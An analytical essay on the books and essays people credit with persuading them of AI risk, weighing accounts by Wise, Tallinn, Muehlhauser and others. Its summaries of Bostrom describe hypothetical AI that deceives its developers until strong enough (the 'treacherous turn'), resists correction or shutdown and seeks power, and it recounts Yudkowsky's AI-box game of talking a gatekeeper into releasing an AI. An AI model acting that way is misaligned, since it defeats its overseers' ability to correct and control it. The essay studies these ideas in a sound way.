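# Books and Essays That People Credit with Convincing Them of AI Risk

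## What the accounts claim and how they could be tested

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Many people who worry about it, including some who now work on it full time, say that a particular book or series of essays convinced them. The same few titles recur in these accounts. It is less clear whether the texts changed readers' minds by argument or gave words and detail to a worry they already had.

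Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen, a Finnish data scientist who could not see why her friends were so worried, looked for people who had worked in machine learning before they took up AI safety. The three who answered had first heard of the subject in different places, but all of them named Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as a deep influence. Hyvärinen had finished the same book in 2021 and told a group chat that she now took the risk much less seriously. If the book can draw in some technically trained readers and put off another, it cannot be the whole cause of either reaction, and something about the readers, the people around them or when they read it also played a part.

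### The argument and the texts

The basic argument is that AI developers will at some point be able to build systems that outperform the best humans at work that brings power, such as science, strategy and persuasion, and that pursue objectives by planning from an accurate picture of the world. Developers will have strong incentives to build these systems, but giving them the right objectives is hard. Making a system more intelligent will not give it the right objectives, because under Bostrom's orthogonality thesis almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. His instrumental convergence thesis is that most goals give an agent reasons to preserve itself, keep its goals unaltered and gather resources. A highly capable system with a faulty objective would therefore have reason to resist correction and to seek power over the people trying to correct it. If enough such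 systems succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Bostrom's best-known illustration is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. In the version Burden and colleagues (2023) retell in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, the machine works out that it can make more paperclips by converting the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory, and that it should stop anyone who tries to interfere.

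A reader can get off this train at several stops. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, split the argument into six premises, each of which assumes the ones before it:

1. Systems of this kind become possible and affordable by 2070.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Building ones that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
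4. Some deployed systems do seek power, with high-impact results (Carlsmith suggests more than a trillion dollars of damage).
5. The problem grows until more or less all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith put the chance that the whole chain holds at about 5 per cent in April 2021 and at more than 10 per cent in May 2022. Critics dispute different steps. A reviewer for Lawfare wrote that a 2025 book making the starkest version of the case leaves three questions unsettled: how hard alignment is (making an AI system act on the values people intend), whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

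Six texts come up repeatedly in the accounts, and they do not all make this argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog essays, known as the Sequences, are mostly about how to think. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, collected about 340 of them in an ebook. MIRI's announcement, *Rationality* (2015), describes the ebook's central focus as probability theory and the sciences of mind, applied to personal dilemmas and philosophical controversies. *The "most important century" blog post series* (Karnofsky, 2021) makes a claim about the pace of history and derives a claim about danger from it. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a story with dated events and two endings, and its writers said that they were trying to predict accurately and were not recommending anything. Penguin's page for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and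 Nate Soares, by contrast advertises a call for an immediate halt. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes their case as being that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI.

| Text | Author | Date | Form | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Sequences | Eliezer Yudkowsky | 2006–2009 (ebook 2015) | Several hundred blog essays | People reason badly in predictable ways and can learn to do better |
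| *Superintelligence* | Nick Bostrom | 2014 | Philosophical book | Machines far smarter than people would be hard to control, and the default outcome is probably catastrophic |
| *Human Compatible* | Stuart Russell | 2019 | Popular book by a computer scientist | Building AI to pursue fixed goals that humans specify is dangerous, and the field needs a different model |
| The Most Important Century | Karnofsky | 2021 | Blog series | AI could speed up science so much that this century becomes the most important ever |
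| *AI 2027* | Kokotajlo and colleagues | April 2025 | Dated scenario, two endings | Superhuman AI could arrive within a few years and matter more than the Industrial Revolution |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Yudkowsky and Soares | September 2025 | Popular book | Whoever builds superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, so development must stop |

A person who credits the Sequences may be reporting a new habit of reasoning, while a person who credits *AI 2027* may be reporting a new view of when advanced AI will arrive.

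### Five things "convinced" can mean

In the loosest sense, crediting a book means that the person first heard of the idea there, which doesn't show whether the book convinced them.

A stronger claim is that the person accepted the argument as true, or as probable enough to matter. Someone can firmly believe in AI risk and still expect things to turn out fine. Carlsmith, for example, put the chance of catastrophe at about one in twenty and called it "disturbingly substantive."

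People can accept for years that superintelligent machines would be dangerous without feeling any urgency, treating the danger as remote, like an asteroid strike. Karnofsky challenges that attitude in the guide to AI posts on his blog, Cold Takes, arguing that if the right kind of AI causes explosive progress, the wilder risks should not necessarily wait until after the near-term ones. A scenario with dates probably also makes the risk feel more urgent, although *AI 2027* added a note in November 2025 explaining that 2027 had been its single most likely year for human-level AI and that its median estimates were somewhat later.

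Ranking AI risk above other problems requires comparing it with pandemics, poverty and other competing concerns. The core argument contains no such comparison, and Carlsmith expressly left it out. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, for example, stopped short of this ranking. In *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), he found that Bostrom had shown an intelligence explosion (a runaway process in which AI improves itself) to be worth serious research now, but he left open whether it was also "the essential task of our age", as Bostrom had written.

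Finally, "convinced" can mean that the person changed their work, such as by taking a new job or a different degree. This doesn't always come after belief and ranking. Nanda was already moving into the field before his own view had settled. In *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, he describes two years of getting into the field, during which others urged him to form his own beliefs and not work on things merely "because people smarter than me cared about it". The pressure nearly made him give up.

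An account that treats these events as one can easily overstate a book's influence. A book may be entirely responsible for introducing someone to the idea but have very little to do with the job they took three years later.

### Four explanations and what each predicts

Conversion by argument means that a reader changes their mind because they follow a text's reasoning and accept it. Confirmation of earlier leanings means that a text helps the reader express, fill out or feel surer of something they were already inclined to believe. Hyvärinen's friends mostly described confirmation. They told her that they had always known AI mattered and had started reading for that reason.

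The text's reasoning may also have played little part in convincing the reader. Some people come to believe in AI risk because they trust a person or group that believes in it, and the book is what that group gives newcomers. With the Sequences, the influence of the text is hard to separate from that of the group. MIRI, which has an interest in the matter, presented the collected essays as an introduction to the ideas that formed much of the rationalist and effective altruism (EA) communities. Rationalists gather around the LessWrong forum and its interest in better reasoning. Members of EA look for the most effective ways of doing good, and many rank AI risk among the top problems. Anyone who read the essays within these communities was also meeting people who already believed in AI risk.

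Advances in AI itself may have convinced people, rather than the books they credit. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out two years into the boom in deep learning, the method of training large neural networks later used to build the GPT language models and a program that beat a world champion at Go. Burden and colleagues credit the book and the boom jointly with drawing talent and money into AI safety. Someone who read the book in those years would have trouble saying which of the two had convinced them.

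The four explanations lead to different expectations about an account:

| Explanation | Timing of the change | Views beforehand | What the reader can restate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion by argument | During or soon after reading, in whatever year that was | Doubt, or no opinion | The steps, and the one that overcame an objection |
| Confirmation of earlier leanings | Interest comes before the book, and reading shifts little | Signs of concern or fascination already | Often the whole argument, but no step that the reader once rejected |
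| Trust in a person or group | After joining a group or hearing a respected person's opinion, sometimes before any reading | High regard for the people, no settled view on AI | Who believes it, more readily than why |
| Reaction to events in AI | Bunched around new systems, for readers and non-readers alike | Doubt that AI would get far, or get there soon | What a particular system did |

Being able to restate the argument does little to distinguish converts from people who were already inclined to believe it, since an enthusiast will know the premises by heart. It is more useful for identifying people who took the conclusion on trust. The bare argument fits in a sentence. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) reduces Carlsmith's later premises to the claims that some capable systems will develop goals misaligned with human goals, that some of these will seek power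 to achieve them, and that humanity will end up permanently disempowered. Someone who followed the argument should be able to restate roughly that much and say which step had seemed doubtful.

Someone who can offer only an analogy has retained less of the argument. A popular analogy is that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, so a more intelligent machine would control ours. Carlsmith, who shares the worry, finds this suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did not steer the evolution of humans, whereas humans can shape many aspects of the machines they build.

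What people believed before reading is a better way to distinguish between the explanations. Someone who was converted should have previously disagreed or at least had no opinion. Unfortunately, the evidence for this is usually people's later accounts of what they used to believe and why they changed their minds, and people can misremember their old opinions.

More than one explanation can also apply to the same person. A reader might hear of AI risk from a trusted friend, accept it because of a book, and change jobs after the release of a new model. Asking which explanation fits each event makes more sense than looking for one that fits them all.

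### Records, credit and missing readers

The obvious way to check a memory is to find a record from the time, such as a dated note, message, review or post. Published opinions serve the same purpose. In 2015 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio questioned whether a large increase in computing power and knowledge would lead to enormously higher intelligence, and suggested that AI research might one day hit a wall of complexity that human minds may face too; Brundage quoted him at length. Ten years later *AI 2027* appeared with a recommendation from Bengio, who thought that such scenarios could illustrate the impact of "emerging risks". These two statements are evidence of his views that doesn't depend on his memory. But they don't show what he thought in the years between, and in neither does he credit a book with changing his mind.

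Even an accurate memory may not settle how much a text mattered. A text's counterfactual credit is the difference it made compared with what the person would have come to believe without it. Suppose a friend tells you about a job opening and you get the job. The friend made a large difference if you would never have heard of the employer otherwise, but only saved you a few hours if you already read its vacancies page every morning. Readers of the canonical texts had a fair number of other sources available. AI Impacts' *List of sources arguing for existential risk from AI* (2022) has 19 entries, including *Superintelligence* and *Human Compatible*. A reader who missed both might have picked up Toby Ord's *The Precipice* or Kelsey Piper's article in Vox.

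But the substitutes are not independent of the originals. Carlsmith's first footnote cites Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Russell, among others, so a person who credits Carlsmith may have been influenced indirectly by books they never read. Counterfactual credit can therefore be smaller or larger than an account suggests, and the person giving the account is badly placed to know which.

Selection on the outcome is a problem with the collection of accounts more than with any single one. The collection includes only people who ended up convinced, and leaves out readers whom the same text did not persuade. Hyvärinen's three respondents, for example, came from the message channel of a course on AI safety, which readers who had found *Superintelligence* silly were unlikely to have joined. Ten accounts of a book changing someone's life would look the same whether twenty people had read it or twenty thousand.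 A better test would give the text to people who did not choose it, and ask them what they think before and afterwards.

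## The LessWrong Sequences: agreeing with an argument years before acting on it

Yudkowsky's Sequences contain several hundred essays. Anyone who finished them had to enjoy them enough to keep reading for months, so selection on the outcome is especially bad here. The accounts are still useful because some of them give separate dates for agreeing with the argument about AI and for acting on it, and these dates can be years apart.

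### What the essays teach

*Read The Sequences*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the Sequences as a "(really long) collection of blog posts" on the science and philosophy of human rationality, with each sequence covering one topic. Yudkowsky began them on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, before LessWrong split off as a separate site.

Most of the essays are not about AI, but they often use it as an example. One series in the list of *Original Sequences*, "The Craft and the Community", covers topics such as why rationalists find it hard to cooperate and how to give money away, and none of its titles mentions AI. "Shut Up and Do the Impossible" is about making a serious effort, and its main example is a game in which Yudkowsky played an AI locked in a box and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into letting him out. He says he succeeded three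 times out of five, according to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* (2018).

The lessons on reasoning also deal with objections that a reader might otherwise raise to the later argument about AI. An early one is that beliefs should "pay rent" by telling you what to expect. In an example from a summary of the MIRI ebook, someone who knows how fast objects fall can predict where the second hand of a watch will be when a dropped bowling ball lands, but a student who has learned from a professor that some writer is a "post-utopian" can't predict anything from it. A reader used to asking what a belief predicts is less likely to dismiss AI risk on the grounds that computers can't really think, and more likely to ask what a particular computer would do.

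Other essays come closer to the argument for AI risk. Those on evolution present natural selection as a process that produces ingenious designs without caring about the creatures it designs, which makes it easier to imagine a machine that is ingenious and indifferent. "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" describes a device that makes any outcome you specify more likely. Your mother is trapped in a burning building, so you ask the device to get her far away from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. This satisfies your request, which left out nearly everything you cared about. A very capable AI could satisfy its objective in the same way, which is much of the reason for thinking that good objectives are hard to specify.

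Yudkowsky seems to have put general reasoning first on purpose. One summary in *The Craft and the Community* asks what you could teach people, without mentioning religion, that would improve their reasoning until they no longer accepted religion. In "Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes", an essay from the same series, he argues that many causes gain when people reason better, because recognizing their merits takes slightly more careful reasoning than usual. A reader who has absorbed the general lessons may find the conclusion about AI only a small further step.

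That makes the effect of the Sequences hard to classify, even for the readers themselves, because two different changes would feel much the same to them. They may have become better judges of arguments, but after several hundred essays they may also have come to trust Yudkowsky and find his examples normal.

Some readers started even further from AI, with the novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which Yudkowsky serialised online between 2010 and 2015. In it, Harry has an Oxford professor for an adoptive father and tries to work out the rules of magic by experiment. *Read The Sequences* says that lots of people doing valuable work in effective altruism became interested through rationalist writing, especially the novel and the Sequences. The post is a recommendation, so this is an enthusiast's impression and not a count. Still, it shows how a person could truthfully say that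 a Harry Potter story led them to AI safety, although the story barely touches the argument for AI risk.

People who credit the Sequences often report a change in how they think. *My intellectual influences*, a blogger's reading list from 2020, puts the ebook under "human minds and thought", alongside *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. When LessWrong users discussed the one thing they had read that most affected their lives, one user chose the ebook. They said they had known from explicit warnings that it would change how they thought forever, but had still underestimated how much. Because they expected the book to transform them, their account is weaker evidence that it did. Their answer also doesn't mention AI risk. A different user, who chose a Wait But Why article on superintelligence, said it had started them on AI alignment and changed the course of their life.

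### Six years between the argument and the worry

Julia Wise's account is valuable partly because she gives unflattering reasons for her initial reluctance to support work on AI risk. In *Messy personal stuff that affected my cause prioritization* (Wise, 2022), she writes that she first learned of AI risk in the summer of 2011, when she read a lot of LessWrong. She didn't like the idea of directing resources toward it because she was already dedicated to global health and did not want a competitor. Donating to MIRI seemed to be the only thing to do about AI, and she didn't understand what MIRI was doing or how it would help. The people involved all seemed to be "California tech guys", which wasn't her culture.

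Wise reconstructed these reasons eleven years later and did not spell them out to herself at the time. Her conscious thoughts then were that misaligned AI might indeed be the end of everything, that this might not be so bad given how much suffering there is in the world, and that she didn't know what anyone was going to do about it anyway.

So Wise had seen the point of the argument in 2011. She doubted Carlsmith's last premise, that the outcome would be a catastrophe. She also doubted a claim that is not part of the core argument, that somebody could do something useful about it. More essays on why AI would be dangerous would probably not have helped, since she had already granted that it might be.

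In 2017 a friend and coworker of Wise's, who had once worked at an early version of MIRI, talked to some of her old friends and became very worried that advanced AI might come soon. The friend was a former civil rights lawyer from Detroit and belonged to Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities. Wise saw her as "My People", and seeing how worried she was made Wise begin to feel "viscerally" that superhuman AI could be very bad for everything she cared about.

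When Wise looked again at what people were doing about AI, she also found more projects, including policy work she could follow more easily. She noticed that her worry about lives containing more suffering than happiness grew stronger when her own depression was worse. Having children gave her a gut feeling that it was extremely important for them to live long and healthy lives. Both bear on the idea that the end of everything might not be so bad. Wise puts the friend first in her account, but it's hard to know whether the same conversation would have had the same effect in 2011.

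Caring about AI risk did not change what she did very much. She became more willing to donate to AI safety, but so had many others, and little of the obvious work still needed funding. She kept giving to global health and to building the effective altruism community, and began encouraging others to consider working on global catastrophic risks.

In January 2024 Spencer Becker-Kahn, a reader who had become more sceptical of AI risk arguments, commented on Wise's post. Wise had concluded that people should sometimes listen to those outside their own subculture. Becker-Kahn thought her story showed something like the opposite, because someone she felt an affinity with had made her feel that she should care. She had not worked through the arguments herself or found experts to defer to. To Becker-Kahn, it sounded as though "an emotional appeal from an old friend" had received more attention than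 the arguments had.

Wise agreed with all of this. She wrote that people do decide which arguments to dig into based on "arbitrary factors and tribalism", and that ideally she would have had a less arbitrary way to choose.

Wise may have conceded slightly too much. Her friend did not have to supply the argument, because she had known it for six years, but the friend did bring news that a person with contacts in the field now expected advanced AI sooner. That is weak evidence, but it bears on how urgent the problem is. Becker-Kahn's point still holds for the choice of messenger. Wise thinks her annoyance with "AI people" should have warned her that group identity was driving her thinking, which suggests that the same news from a Californian programmer would have influenced her much less.

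Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* criticizes people in AI safety for long giving more weight to closed-door meetings and long, information-dense blog posts than to engaging the public. Wise had read such posts, but she had lacked somebody like herself who took them seriously.

Erin Braid, another commenter on Wise's post, read the Sequences around 2012 and quickly agreed that superintelligent systems not perfectly aligned with human values could go really badly. But Braid was uncomfortable with AI's prominence in effective altruism, and sometimes angry about it, because without AI the movement might have appealed to more people and saved more children from malaria.

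By 2022 the resentment had gone, partly because Braid thought that many people would dislike effective altruism anyway and that AI safety had become more concrete. The Sequences had been extremely insistent "without much in the way of actual asks". The available options seemed to be things like moving to Berkeley or spending $100,000 on cryonics (freezing bodies in the hope of reviving them later), which looked to Braid like ways of proving oneself a True Believer. Braid had also noted a third reason the year before, about practice in thinking about longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter enormously, but could no longer remember exactly what the note meant.

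Wise and Braid both say that there was little to do, which is a good reason for not acting on an argument you accept. A long delay is therefore poor evidence that a text failed to convince someone. Their eventual decision to act is equally poor evidence about the text, because by then other people had created the jobs and projects that made acting possible.

### Jaan Tallinn and the bug he could not find

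Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype with a background in physics and programming, was looking for something to do next when he found Yudkowsky's writing. He told the story in April 2026 on *Manifold*, the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast. In 2008, or perhaps 2007, he began reading the essays and wrote his own software to make them easier to follow. It put them in chronological order, marked which links were worth clicking and cut off each comment thread where Yudkowsky stopped replying. Eventually Tallinn decided that Yudkowsky could write faster than Tallinn could read, and emailed him. They met in 2009, and after that Tallinn was "basically" sold.

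At Effective Altruism Global in 2018, Tallinn said that the step that persuaded him was recursive self-improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good set out the idea in 1965, and Tallinn came across it in Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias. Good reasoned that a machine better than humans at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could then do the same, until machines left human intelligence far behind. Tallinn said that he treats an argument like a program and looks for a bug. If he can't find one, he gives the conclusion some probability.

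This account comes closest, among those of the Sequences, to describing conversion by argument. It names the text, the step in the argument and how the reader checked it. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) is a record from fairly soon afterwards, consisting of a paraphrased transcript of a May 2011 phone call, edited by both men, and the emails that followed. Tallinn said that the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then known, had first brought the problem to his attention. He put the probability of dying in an AI disaster in double digits.

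Holden Karnofsky, who was sceptical, asked why an AI could not simply predict the results of different actions and report them, much as Google Maps suggests a route without driving the car. Tallinn admitted that he had not considered one version of this. The next day he sent back three cases:

- The system is too weak to foresee the effects of changing its own code, in which case it is no more powerful than its creators in the way that matters.
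- It is strong enough, and makes the changes, which is the runaway process that Good described.
- It is strong enough but holds back, in which case someone need only connect it to a simple program with a goal to produce a disaster.

Karnofsky questioned why the third system would need special safeguards to hold it back. Tallinn agreed that his wording had been too ambiguous and rewrote it, citing "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" in the same email. Finding and repairing a gap in your own version of Good's argument takes a better grasp of it than reciting it from memory, but an exchange in 2011 can't show how Tallinn came to his view two or more years earlier.

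Accounts differ on when Tallinn discovered Yudkowsky's writing. Popular Science begins the story in 2007 with "Staring into the Singularity", an older Yudkowsky essay outside the Sequences, followed by most of a year of reading. Labenz, in *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, dates the discovery to about 2009. The exact year matters less than whether Tallinn was convinced before he met Yudkowsky, because their four-hour conversation could easily have had the effect that Tallinn credits to the essays.

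According to Popular Science, Tallinn wrote in his first email, before the meeting, that he agreed that preparing for AI to surpass human intelligence was "one of the top tasks for humanity". His words at the time suggest that the essays had already persuaded him that the argument was sound and that the problem deserved high priority. He gave the Singularity Institute $5,000 after the meeting, and more than $600,000 by 2018.

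Tallinn's case also complicates the idea that people need to feel the danger before they act. He told Hsu that he finds the predicament horrible when he reasons about it, but still doesn't respond to it intuitively. He doesn't lose sleep over it, and some of his friends think he should train himself to be more alarmed. It took Wise six years after seeing the argument to feel the danger, while Tallinn has worked on the problem for about seventeen years largely without that feeling. However, he had money, free time and no rival cause, and donating to a small institute in California was an obvious thing for him to do, though that prospect had put Wise off.

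Tallinn then influenced others much as the lawyer from Detroit had influenced Wise. In CSER's *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, the philosopher Huw Price recalls sharing a taxi with Tallinn, who thought he was as likely to die in an AI-related accident as from heart disease or cancer. Tallinn told Effective Altruism Global that Price had heard the arguments many times before, but took them seriously only once someone with a practical reputation in software did. The two later founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge with the astronomer Martin Rees.

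### Luke Muehlhauser and the beliefs he already held

Luke Muehlhauser moved much faster. After losing his evangelical Christian faith, he started a popular blog, Common Sense Atheism, where he wrote a lot about critical thinking. In *My Own Story*, from *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, he says this interest led him to LessWrong "in mid 2010, I think", where he came across Good's paragraph. It "ran me over like a train", because it followed from things he already believed. He spent a week looking for counterarguments, found none that changed his mind, and accepted that an intelligence explosion was likely if scientific progress continued.

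Muehlhauser quotes a shortened version of Good's paragraph that leaves open whether the machines would be friendly. His earlier reading of the philosopher David Hume and the psychologist Joshua Greene had already convinced him that an arbitrary AI would almost certainly not share human values. He then spent a month reading nearly everything Yudkowsky had written, along with articles by Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. He joined the Singularity Institute's visiting fellows programme, left his job in Los Angeles, moved to Berkeley and later became the institute's executive director.

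LessWrong introduced Muehlhauser to the idea, but a paragraph from 1965 persuaded him, and he read most of Yudkowsky's writing after accepting the main point. The Sequences therefore made less difference to his view than a survey answer of "LessWrong" would imply, though he might never have seen the paragraph without the site.

Muehlhauser's account is also hard to classify as either conversion by argument or confirmation of earlier leanings. He already held the premises but had not drawn the conclusion, which still counts as conversion by argument, since an argument can only work from premises that the reader accepts. It would be confirmation if he had wanted the conclusion to be true. He raises this possibility himself, imagining a critic who says that he grew up expecting a super-powerful being to arrive and the world to end, lost that sense of purpose along with his faith, and found a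 replacement in AI.

Muehlhauser's reply in *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* is fairly honest. He objects that the charge does not address the evidence, but grants that facts about his psychology should affect how far readers trust him. He doesn't remember feeling that Christ's return was imminent, although his theology committed him to it. He admits he is drawn to "epic" things, such as the rock band Muse and the film *Avatar*. Spending a week looking for counterarguments to something that already seems clearly true is not a very demanding test either.

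The dated evidence is thin but consistent with his story. LessWrong (2011) lists a discussion page for the series on 26 November 2011, which would date his account to within about eighteen months of the events. That June, a fan of his blog wrote in a post also titled *Common Sense Atheism* (2011) that Muehlhauser spent "an enormous amount of time" on Yudkowsky's writings. Neither source could confirm what happened during that first week.

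Muehlhauser also writes that some of his own readers had thought this sort of talk about AI was "pretty kooky". But they respected his willingness to admit mistakes, so when he began to take it seriously, they wondered whether there was more to it and followed him to LessWrong. Any of them who later became convinced could reasonably name the Sequences as the cause, and could easily leave out that they started reading because they trusted Muehlhauser.

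## Superintelligence: the book most often named, and what its readers say it did

Muehlhauser pieced together the argument about AI from a 1965 paragraph, some articles and several hundred blog essays. Since 2014, newcomers have been able to get it from one book, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. It is probably the book people name most often when they explain why they worry about AI, though this is based on an impression of the accounts rather than a tally. All three practitioners Hyvärinen questioned named it. Most readers who changed their minds don't say which step of the argument convinced them, though they should be able to, because Bostrom takes the steps in order.

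### The steps of the argument

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in "virtually all domains of interest", as quoted in Elektor's *OpenAI*. He starts by considering five paths to one: programming an AI, copying a scanned human brain into software, improving brains biologically (by selecting embryos, for example), connecting brains to computers, and organising people and machines into better networks. He expects the machine routes to lead furthest. Having several paths makes superintelligence more likely to arrive, and a reader who doubts that programmers will ever write such an AI still has to rule out the other four.

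Bostrom calls the passage from roughly human-level machines to superintelligence the takeoff. It could be slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) or fast (minutes, hours or days), and he thinks a slow one is unlikely. He reasons that a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the skilled effort put into improving it, divided by how hard it is to improve, which he calls recalcitrance.

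A simple case shows how this could produce an explosion. Let I be the system's intelligence, c the constant effort of its human engineers and R a constant recalcitrance, and suppose that the system adds effort of its own equal to I. Then:

dI/dt = (c + I) / R

While I is small, the engineers do nearly all the work and progress is steady. Once I is much larger than c, the system is mostly improving itself and its growth becomes roughly exponential. This is I. J. Good's idea written as an equation, and it depends heavily on recalcitrance, R, staying constant. If R rises in proportion to I, because each improvement makes the next one harder to find, growth settles back to a steady pace. Bostrom thinks recalcitrance could be low around the human level, partly because a machine that can read could absorb much of what people have written, and its owners could run it on more hardware.

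The speed of the takeoff affects who ends up in charge. In a takeoff lasting days, a project a few months ahead could have a superintelligence before its nearest rival had anything close. Bostrom calls this a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one project dominate the world.

*Superintelligence* then presents two theses about goals. The orthogonality thesis shows only that a superintelligent machine *could* have a goal that people would hate. Bostrom argues that this is likely because a simple goal, such as making paperclips, is much easier to write into a machine than human well-being. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, a machine with almost any goal would have reason to make itself smarter and develop better technology.

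The last step is control. Developers could limit what the machine can do, for instance by cutting it off from the internet or installing tripwires that shut it down. They could also try to choose its goals. Bostrom finds problems with every method. One of the most awkward is that a weak machine with bad goals would have reason to behave as well in the laboratory as a safe one, because its developers would otherwise alter it or switch it off. The "treacherous turn" is Bostrom's term for the moment when such a machine becomes strong enough to stop pretending.

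Readers have taken different messages from the book. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, an early critic, read it partly as a case for regulation. In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015), he describes Bostrom as arguing that governments should heavily regulate advanced AI development and perhaps restrict it to a small set of approved researchers.

### The cyclist in Richmond Park

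*No-one in my org puts money in their pension* (Tobes, 2024) describes a man listening to the audiobook of *Superintelligence* while cycling loops of Richmond Park, in south-west London, in the summer of 2018. The scene is one of a series of short scenes that run from 2017 to 2023.

Tobes talked to people about AI before he read the book. In late summer 2017 he went walking in the Mendip Hills with about twenty members of the Effective Altruism London community. One of them, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told him that AI able to do anything a human can do was coming soon and would be the most important thing humanity had ever done. Tobes didn't really believe him, but thought it would be very weird if that were true and so few people were seriously talking about it. After many more surprising conversations, he decided to read up on the subject.

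He recalls three parts of Bostrom's argument from the ride: orthogonality, the usefulness of power for a very wide range of goals, and a long list of ways to prevent disaster, with reasons why many of them won't work. He doesn't single out any of these as what persuaded him. The argument sounded like science fiction to him, and although he noticed "some vague discomfort", he was more worried about sunburn.

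A few weeks later he was at an event for people working in policy, held at an Italian restaurant. By then the arguments had been "swimming around" his mind, and he felt the danger approaching. He told two other guests that he didn't understand how anyone was going to set policy for it. One of them, a friend, answered that experts expected really powerful AI to take at least 40 more years. This reassured him a little, but not completely.

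The friend's estimate was much later than the one Tobes had just heard from Bostrom, whose surveys of AI experts gave an even chance of human-level machines by 2040, 22 years away in 2018. She may well have had a newer survey in mind. Still, Tobes became less worried after hearing her estimate, and he doesn't mention comparing it with Bostrom's. Her confidence may have reassured him as much as her evidence did.

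The fear took years to return. In spring 2021 a PhD student in machine learning told Tobes that he thought AI was actually going to kill him, and Tobes wondered if lockdown had made the man lonely. In 2022 an alignment researcher told Tobes that everyone at his workplace paid the minimum into their pensions because they doubted they would need the money. Tobes spent the next few weeks wondering whether to cut his own contributions.

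By February 2023 he had a vague sense of doom most mornings. He lists possible causes, including his existing beliefs about how hard alignment is, the pace of OpenAI's releases, the many posts he had been reading, the winter darkness, his tendency towards anxiety and not having secured funding for his work. The following month a friend asked for his probability of doom, and he settled on "maybe like 20%". That June he hosted an event on AI governance for about 70 people.

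*Superintelligence* presumably supplied some of those existing beliefs about alignment, though Tobes doesn't say so. When he explained his fears to his family at Easter 2023, he told them that people exterminate ants, and not the other way round, because people are more intelligent, and that a much smarter machine with different goals might be enough to end everything. That is recognisably Bostrom's argument, but he could also have got it from five years of conversations and blog posts. He also told them about terrible wars and AI-powered totalitarianism, neither of which requires humans to lose control of AI.

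Tobes's early disbelief counts against the idea that he was only confirming what he already leaned toward. If the argument alone converted him, it didn't do so in the simplest way, by worrying him as soon as he had followed it to the end, because he was calm during the ride. An argument can take a while to sink in, and the weeks between the park and the restaurant would fit that. But Tobes warns that his memory is only "so so", and he wrote the post more than five years after the ride. The post is also carefully constructed, and a writer who wants dread to build from scene to scene has a reason to remember himself as untroubled near the beginning.

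Tobes also posted *No one in my org puts money in their pension* on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a commenter described a much faster change. The commenter, who credited no book, said that developments in the previous week, mainly Google's Gemini 1.5 model and to a lesser extent OpenAI's video generator Sora, had left them confident enough to regret every pension contribution.

### The reader who checked his Goodreads page

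Another reader says in an online comment that he probably first heard an argument for AI risk in 2015, the year he read both *Superintelligence* and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. According to his Goodreads reading log, he finished the novel on 4 March, ten days before Yudkowsky finished publishing it.

He recalls reading the novel in a couple of weeks, and learning about Yudkowsky's views on AI between January and March from people on a Reddit forum for the novel's fans. Given the date, if he is right about how fast he read, he was probably on the forum mostly in late February and March.

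Goodreads is less help with what he was trying to establish. He concludes that *Superintelligence* was his first exposure to the arguments, and assumes he found it through a recommendation connected with the novel. But the fans on Reddit had mentioned AI, so he may have picked up a short version of the arguments there. A reading log also can't show what he thought when he finished the book, and he says he doesn't know when he first put a probability on AI causing doom.

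He is much clearer about his earlier leanings. Since childhood, he had assumed that humanity would probably go extinct before it spread across the galaxy. If people did go on to fill hundreds of billions of star systems, everyone alive today would belong to a minuscule first fraction of all the humans who will ever live, and he found that an extraordinary thing to take for granted. (Philosophers call a version of this reasoning the doomsday argument, and Bostrom has written about it at length.)

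So when he met the argument about AI, he already believed that something would stop humanity from reaching the stars. He could see how something smarter than humans that did not share their goals might wipe them out, and he thought this might be the cause. He mentions the argument's step about goals, but not the takeoff or the failure of control methods. He says he never needed a concrete picture of how AI would kill everyone to feel that it could.

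If he remembers his childhood expectations correctly, this is about as clear a case of confirmation as the accounts contain. The book did move him from expecting extinction in general to suspecting a particular cause, but a good book about engineered pandemics might have led him to suspect a different one.

### Two readers who wrote down their reactions

Ian Hogarth took notes while reading *Superintelligence* and posted them as *My notes on Superintelligence by Bostrom*, thinking that a few friends might be interested. In 2023 the British government appointed him to chair the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, so his notes are a rare record of what someone who later worked on AI safety noticed when he read the book.

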